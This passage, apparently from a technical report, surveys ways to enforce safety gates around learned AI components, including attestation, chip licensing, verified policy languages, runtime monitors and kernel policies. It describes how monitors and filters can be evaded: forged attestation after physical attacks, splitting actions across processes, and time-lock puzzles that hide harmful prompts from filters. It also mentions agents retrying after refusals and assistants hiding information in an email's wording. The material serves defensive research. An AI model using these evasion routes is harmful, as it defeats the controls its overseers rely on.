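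Approved software can also run a model that misbehaves. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that protected hardware keeps the owner from reading the model but does not limit what the model does through the connections it is allowed to use. It therefore recommends adding a gate that applies fixed rules to the model's actions. If that gate is part of the measured software, the owner can't remove it without losing the key.

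Measurements also don't establish facts about the outside world. The hospital can still set its clock back without changing the software, and a machine's owner can feed false signals to its GPS receiver or light sensor. The developer therefore needs a trusted source for every fact the gate tests, such as a signed timestamp from its own server.

A key is hard to take back once the service has released it. Microsoft recommends treating the release as a renewable lease, which expires unless the machine supplies fresh evidence. If the developer withdraws a machine's approval, a 24-hour lease lets it continue for at most another 24 hours, provided the approved software deletes the key on time. A ship's computer that is offline for a month would need a lease of at least a month, so withdrawing its approval could take that long to have an effect. A lease also can't recover weights that have already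 leaked.

As NVIDIA points out, whoever runs the machine can always deny service by switching it off, blocking its network or refusing to start the program. This doesn't matter if the gate only has to prevent unauthorised use, but it matters a great deal if the protected software also contains the fallback.

The most serious weakness is physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that manufacturers have made trusted execution environments fast by making them less resistant to physical attacks. *CloakLM* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's recent GPUs, which keep the weights unencrypted in their own memory and only control which software may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. This compromise is reasonable in a cloud data centre, where the operator guards the building and has a reputation to lose, but it is poorly suited to a gate meant to restrain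 the operator.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on the trusted execution environments of current server processors. Some gave a person with access to the machine the secret keys that sign attestation evidence. With such a key, an operator could produce valid evidence for an approved machine while running something else. The key-release service would then release the weights and record every check as passed. Attested key release therefore protects strongly against administrators who work through software, but much less against an owner with technical skill, money and time alone with the hardware.

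### Chips that stop without a licence

Governments could apply the same principle to computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that work at full speed only with a valid digital licence. Each chip would contain a meter that records how much work it has done and a mechanism that slows or stops it when the licence runs out. The meter could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. A licence for 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles would last about 30 days on a chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles a second, and longer if the owner switched the chip off for some of that time.

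Each licence carries a digital signature, which the chip checks with a public key stored in memory that nobody can alter. This prevents owners from writing their own licences. Each licence also names one particular chip, so it won't work on another. It carries a serial number too, and the chip rejects numbers lower than the last one it used, which prevents the owner from reusing old licences. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip can check all of this without a connection to the issuer.

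An issuer could make renewal depend on where the chip is. A server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel at most 300 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds shows the chip is within 1,500 km. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the location less certain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst about where the chip is. The method fails if the owner can extract the chip's private key and use it somewhere else.

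Many of the parts already exist. Secure Boot, common on personal computers, stops a machine from starting if its basic software lacks a valid signature. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, and modern GPUs already record many of the quantities that a meter could use. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as "nascent". Engineers still need to find out whether owners could tamper with the meter or get around the slowdown, and whether the scheme would work for hundreds of thousands of chips. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking, the related idea of tying a model to particular secure hardware, could help only in niche applications, and they consider its usefulness for releasing models in stages unclear.

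A licence also restricts the amount of computation rather than its purpose. A chip that counts clock cycles allows the same number whether it is predicting the weather or training a dangerous model. To tell these uses apart, the issuer would need other evidence about how the owner uses the chip, and collecting that evidence raises separate objections.

### The case against chip licences

Whoever issues the licences could shut down other people's data centres. A government might use this power to win a trade dispute or silence a critic, and the information it collects to enforce the rules could reveal trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on these mechanisms, accept that central control brings risks of surveillance and overreach, but say engineers could design systems in which several parties issue licences together and chips report only limited information. If three of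 five countries had to sign each licence, no single country could stop a chip or keep it running, but any three could stop it by refusing to sign.

Outages are a more ordinary danger. If the issuer's computers fail, working chips stop when their licences run out, and many could stop at about the same time. Longer licences reduce this risk but give a dishonest owner more time before a chip stops. A two-day outage would have no effect on chips with monthly licences renewed a week early, but it could stop every chip with a daily licence. Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it would do less harm to a hospital that depends on it, but would leave a rule-breaker with some computing power.

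The licensing system could have security flaws. A thief who stole the issuer's private signing key could write licences for any chip. Unless the designers had included spare keys, replacing the stolen one would be difficult, because the chips store the matching public key in unchangeable memory. O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, a small number of trusted parts, regular audits and, for the most critical software, mathematical proof. They also distinguish owners who would spend little and fear discovery from those who would spend heavily and don't mind being caught. A licence too weak to stop a hostile government might still deter a company with a contract and a reputation to protect.

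Cost and delay may be the hardest objections to answer. Changes to a chip's design can take several years to reach production, and a sealed, tamper-resistant case makes a hot chip harder to cool. Supporters point out that few people would be affected, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. They also argue that reliable controls could reduce the need for broader export bans, so manufacturers could sell to more countries. O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might require extremely high confidence before relaxing existing bans. Meanwhile, manufacturers are selling more and more chips without these controls, and those chips will keep working without a licence unless someone finds a way to retrofit them.

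## Verifying the gate when the component cannot be verified

Nobody can verify a learned component by reading its parameters, but a gate can be small and have a precise specification, so engineers can sometimes prove that it works. Each proof covers only part of the separation argument. A correct rule doesn't help if the sensor is wrong, and a correct program doesn't help if nobody has switched it on. Developers therefore need evidence about four things:

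| What to verify | Premises it supports | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | A gate can enforce the constraint, and the condition captures the requirement | Automated analysis, review by people |
| The gate's code | The gate reaches the right verdict, and the verdict stands | Proof, testing |
| Assumptions about the world | The gate can tell whether the condition holds, and the fallback is safe | Measurement |
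| The gate's presence in the running system | Everything passes through the gate, and nobody can remove it | Inspection, test proposals, attestation |

### Checking the rules before anything runs

A basic test of a rule set is whether it ever forbids anything. A rule that blocks transfers when the day's total is both above $500 and below $400 never applies, and a mistake like this is easy to miss among hundreds of rules. A program that finds every such mistake would be useful.

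Ray proves that no checker can always tell whether a rule set ever forbids anything if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and may test whether a counter is zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, given enough steps. Someone could therefore write a rule set that simulates an arbitrary computer program, one step per proposed action, and forbids something only if the program halts. The checker could then tell whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

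A gate can still enforce such a rule set, because it only has to work out one step at a time, but the developer has no general method for predicting what the rules will do. A checker may succeed on many rule sets, since the proof only shows that it can't succeed on all of them.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language for which the check always works. Its counters can only rise, and each comparison involves a fixed number and either one counter or one counter plus the proposed amount. Two simplifications then reduce the endless possibilities to a finite number:

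- **Large totals are equivalent.** If the cap is $500 and totals are in whole dollars, a total above $500 can never come back down. The checker can treat all such totals as one value, which leaves 502 values to consider.
- **One recipient is enough.** Each recipient has a separate counter under the same rules. If the rules can ever block a payment in a system with a million recipients, they can also do so in a system with one.

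To enforce a daily cap, the gate can start a new counter for each recipient and day instead of resetting a counter at midnight. The language covers spending caps, quotas, rate limits, identity checks before access, and the ban on sending anything after revocation. It doesn't cover a rule that total refunds may never exceed total sales, because that rule compares two counters. The difference between two rising totals can fall, so such comparisons can make the general problem unsolvable again.

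The analysis needs a moderate amount of memory but may take very long in the worst case. Enforcement takes much less computation. The gate needs about 20 comparisons to find one recipient's total among a million. Ray proved these results by hand and used a script to check small cases, with caps of up to three and sequences of up to five actions. He notes that the script is not a computer-checked proof.

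Checking that a rule can forbid something gives only weak assurance, because a cap mistakenly entered as $5,000 instead of $500 would pass. Catching that error requires a more specific check, such as whether the rules ever allow a transfer above $500 in a day.

### What Amazon has proved about Cedar

Amazon's Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, is designed to make such questions answerable. An application sends each request to Cedar's authorizer. The authorizer allows the request if at least one *permit* policy applies and no *forbid* policy does. For example, a shop could use these two policies for an agent that handles refunds:

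```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.customerVerified };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.amount > 200 };
```

The agent can then refund $150 to a verified customer, but not $250, and it can't refund anything to an unverified one.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how Amazon checks that Cedar itself works. They wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved the following about the model:

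- A request is denied if any forbid policy applies, or if no permit policy does. If it is allowed, some permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference.
- When Cedar speeds up a decision by selecting only the policies relevant to a request, the decision stays the same.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, provided the request and the data have the declared form.
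- Cedar's functions always finish.

The property about type errors matters for safety because Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation fails. Suppose the forbid policy above contained the typo `resource.amuont`. Every evaluation of that policy would fail, Cedar would ignore it, and the permit policy would allow a verified customer a refund of $5,000. The validator catches such mistakes if developers use it. Its guarantee covers only type errors, so Cedar could still ignore a forbid policy because of another error, such as integer overflow.

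According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, people who rely on these proofs need to trust only Lean's small proof-checking core. But the proofs are about the model, which has about 1,700 lines, and customers run a separate program with about 15,700 lines of Rust. To link the two, Amazon generates millions of random policies and requests every day and checks that the model and the Rust program give the same answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random tests exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar, including six found by comparing the Rust authorizer with the model. In these tests, the Rust authorizer typically took 10 microseconds to reach a decision.

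A newer set of proofs covers questions about the policies themselves. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes tools that translate Cedar policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a counterexample. To check that a policy set denies everything, for instance, it searches for a request that the policies would allow. Torlak proved two things about five analyses that Amazon uses:

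- **Soundness:** if the solver correctly finds that there is no counterexample, the property holds for every request of the declared form.
- **Completeness:** if the solver finds a counterexample, the tools can turn it into an actual request that breaks the property.

The proofs assume that the solver's answer is correct, and Amazon again uses the Lean versions to test its production code rather than running them for customers. In eight example applications, the analysis took less than 20 milliseconds to translate each question and less than 40 milliseconds to solve it, and it revealed possible mistakes in three of the applications.

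Cedar avoids Ray's undecidable case because each decision depends only on the policies, the current request and the data that comes with it. To enforce a daily cap, the application therefore has to keep the running total and supply it with each request, and Cedar's proofs don't cover that calculation. According to Cedar's documentation, application developers are also responsible for writing the right policies. The application also has to request a decision before it acts, because Cedar evaluates only the requests it receives.

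### Deriving a monitor from a proved model

For vehicles and robots, a proof also has to cover physics. Engineers can write a mathematical model of a car that may accelerate only while it has enough room to stop, and prove that the modelled car never hits an obstacle. The real car may have a learned controller that ignores this rule, or weaker brakes than the model assumes. ModelPlex, a method presented by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer in 2014, derives checks from the model to detect both problems:

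1. Engineers model the permitted control decisions and the physics, and prove that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex writes down a logical statement that the model permits a step from the previous state to the current one.
3. Further proof steps turn this statement into arithmetic conditions on values that the car can measure.
4. While the car drives, a monitor evaluates these conditions in every control cycle and switches to the fallback if one is false.

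Some of the conditions concern the controller's decisions. For example, if the car has too little room to accelerate safely, the monitor rejects a proposal to accelerate before it takes effect. The monitor works regardless of what produced the proposal. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and Platzer applied such monitors to reinforcement learning.

Other conditions concern the car's actual motion, so the monitor can also test an assumption about the world. If the model assumes braking at 5 m/s² or more, the car should lose at least 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. If it loses only 0.3 m/s, perhaps because the road is wet, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. But the monitor can detect this only after the car has started to brake. If the car began braking at the last safe moment for a dry road, it can no longer stop in time. ModelPlex can allow for disturbances in advance if engineers can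 specify their maximum size, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier.

The guarantee assumes that sensor errors stay within the range the model allows, that the monitor runs on time, and that the fallback works from the state where it takes over. Translation into machine code can also introduce faults. A later project, VeriPhy, extended the chain of proofs to executable code. The monitor should need little computation, since it only does arithmetic on a few numbers, but deriving the conditions can take considerable expert work.

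### Checks in the operating system's kernel

A software agent has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or use the network. A gate in the kernel therefore covers far more routes to these actions than one that inspects the agent's tool calls. It can check what a Python program does without analysing its source code. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which compiles written policies into small programs that run inside the Linux kernel.

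One policy stops an attacker from moving from one computer to another. Many legitimate programs read a login key, connect to another computer or run a command, so the policy kills a process only if it does all three in that order. The compiler also uses Basin's distinction between events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe. It rejects any policy that tries to block an event that the kernel reports only afterwards. For a missed deadline, it accepts nothing stronger than an alert.

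Galletta proves that the abstract monitor for each policy raises no false alarms and misses no violations, as long as it receives every relevant event. The proofs are on paper and not yet checked by computer. They also don't cover the program that runs, so users have to trust the compiler, the program that loads the policies, the kernel and the hardware. The kernel checks that each loaded program will finish and uses memory safely, but not that it implements the policy. The program can also behave differently from the abstract monitor. For example, the monitor can remember any number of open deadlines, but the program drops the least recently used one when its table is full.

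The guarantee also assumes that attackers don't try to evade a policy they know about, for example by spreading the three steps across several processes. This is a strong assumption for an agent that tries other commands after a refusal. BPFence includes partial countermeasures, such as passing a process's history to the processes it starts.

On a laptop, opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor. BPFence added the following:

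| Policy | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Covers other processes only | 61 ns | 4.6% |
| One rule about a file's path | 240 ns | 18.2% |
| Twenty rules about a file's path | 295 ns | 22.4% |
| Ten remembered events | 432 ns | 32.8% |

Most of the delay from a single rule comes from looking up the file's path, so extra rules add little. In a test of a whole application, a web server handled 5.5% fewer requests per second with a policy loaded. These delays are negligible for an agent whose model takes a second to choose each action, since even an action that opened 10,000 files would take only about 4 milliseconds longer.

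### Confirming that the gate is in place

A proof about a gate applies only while the gate is running and everything passes through it. In BPFence, a policy that depends on past events must be in place before the process starts, or the monitor will miss whatever happened earlier. BPFence also fills in the list of processes a policy covers before activating the policy, because without that list the policy would briefly apply to every process on the machine.

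Operators can check that a gate is present by regularly sending it harmless proposals that it must refuse, such as a transfer of $501 between two test accounts. A refusal shows that the gate covers that route at that moment, but not that it covers every route. If someone else runs the machine, remote attestation can add evidence about which software has loaded.

### What testing can show

Much of the evidence about the world has to come from measurement. Suppose a gate wrongly permits a fraction *p* of the proposals that it should refuse, and developers test it on *n* independent examples. The chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

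(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, *p* is then no more than about 3/*n*. To support a claim that the gate misses at most one violation in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 trials without a single miss. If one miss occurs, they need about 474,000 trials in total for the same claim.

On one machine, 300,000 trials of a minute each would take 208 days. Software gates are much faster to test, but each trial needs a proposal that the gate should refuse, and these may be scarce. If they make up 1% of ordinary traffic, the developers have to collect and label 30 million proposals to get 300,000. Galletta tested BPFence on seven policies with one simulated attack each, and it handled all seven correctly. Even if these had been random, independent samples of real attacks, the miss rate could still have been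 as high as 35%.

The bound also requires the trials to be independent. The German drone's camera could take 300,000 pictures in less than six hours, but a detector that misses a person in one picture will probably miss the same person in the next. Six hours over one airfield might provide only a few dozen independent trials.

The bound no longer holds when conditions change, because the rate *p* applies only to the situations the developers sampled. A gate with a perfect record in summer may fail often in snow, and no number of summer trials can rule this out. Conformal calibration has the same weakness, since it also requires future cases to resemble the labelled ones.

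The bound does not hold against an adversary, even if conditions stay the same. If a gate misses one violation in 100,000, an attacker who finds that one can use it every time. Random testing still helps against attackers by finding bugs, but this calls for different tests. Disselkoen and colleagues found that completely random policies mostly led to error messages, so they generated policies that matched the data and steered the tests towards code that had not yet run. Such tests find faults sooner, but their failure rate does not estimate how often real requests will fail.

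### When the gate is itself a learned model

Many proposed gates contain a learned judge because their rules depend on meaning. For Ray's payment assistant, developers can write the $500 cap as a formula and prove that a program applies it to every possible transfer. They can't prove that a judge correctly applies the rule against emailing personal data, because no formula defines which texts contain personal data. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to a picture don't alter the network's answer, but mostly for networks far smaller than a language model.

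Developers can still prove properties of the code around the judge, for example that no email leaves without a verdict, that the code blocks the email if the judge crashes, and that nothing can change the text after the judge has scored it. These proofs don't establish that the judge's verdicts are right, so developers have to measure how often they are.

Measurement may not be enough against an attacker, for a reason that comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient external filter can recognise every harmful prompt. The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of calculation that nobody can speed up. It works roughly as follows:

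1. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes more calculation than the filter can do, but less than the model can.
2. The attacker puts the puzzle into an ordinary prompt, in a place where random-looking text is normal.
3. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one with random text in the same place, so it has to permit both or block both.
4. The model solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

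A second result is that, in one setting, filtering the model's outputs is also infeasible. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgement. If this applied to every gate, it would seriously weaken the separation argument, which relies on keeping safety outside the component.

The proofs are narrower than that conclusion suggests. They show that models with this weakness exist, not that every model has it. They assume that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The result about prompts also requires the filter to have less computing power than the model. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, though running it might then take as much computation as running the model.

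The result about prompts concerns filters that have to recognise what a text will make a model do, which a narrow rule on actions doesn't need to do. Suppose a locked message contains an instruction for the payment assistant to send $700 to a stranger. The bank can carry out the transfer only if it receives the recipient and the amount in readable form, so a gate with a $500 cap blocks it there, however well the attacker hid the instruction.

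This reply is only as good as the rules on actions. The gate would permit a $400 transfer to the same stranger, because the amount is below the cap. The gate also doesn't help when the action is itself a piece of text. An assistant could hide a diagnosis in the wording of a harmless-looking email, and a rule that checks only the recipient would let the email through if the address were on the approved list. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing fewer recipients or replacing free text with fixed forms, but both make the assistant less useful.

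### Evidence after retraining

Developers may replace a learned component every few weeks, so it matters which evidence they have to collect again. This depends on whether the evidence refers to how the component behaves:

| Evidence | After the component changes |
|---|---|
| Analysis of rules about amounts, recipients or identity | Still valid |
| Proofs and tests of the gate's code | Still valid |
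| Braking distances and sensor errors | Still valid if they hold wherever the new component may take the system |
| Limits on where the component works reliably | Collect again |
| Error rates of a learned judge | Collect again, using the new component's proposals |
| Behaviour after a refusal, and the share of useful work that gets through | Collect again |
| List of routes around the gate | Check again if the component has new tools or permissions |
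| Attestation of the installed software | Approve the new version if the measurements include the component |

Wan and colleagues proved a limit on violations, but it still applies after such a change only if the error rates it assumes hold for every component. A judge's measured error rate usually doesn't, because the new model may phrase its proposals differently. A bank that had tested its judge on 300,000 emails from the old model would have no firm bound for the new one. The theorem also requires that nothing the component supplies can influence the set of permitted actions, so it doesn't cover a gate that reads the component's own explanations.

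Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down the assumptions at the boundary between a learned component and the software around it, such as the operating conditions and the expected uncertainty. They treat these descriptions as versioned documents that must change with the model, its training data and its area of use. If each test result also names the versions of the component and the gate it covers, developers can tell after an update which results no longer apply.

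A change to the gate also requires new evidence, but proofs can greatly reduce the work. Lean takes about three minutes to recheck all the proofs that Disselkoen and colleagues describe, so developers quickly learn whether a small change has broken one. New features take longer. When Amazon made three substantial additions to Cedar, Torlak took four to eight days per addition to extend the proofs about Cedar's analyses.
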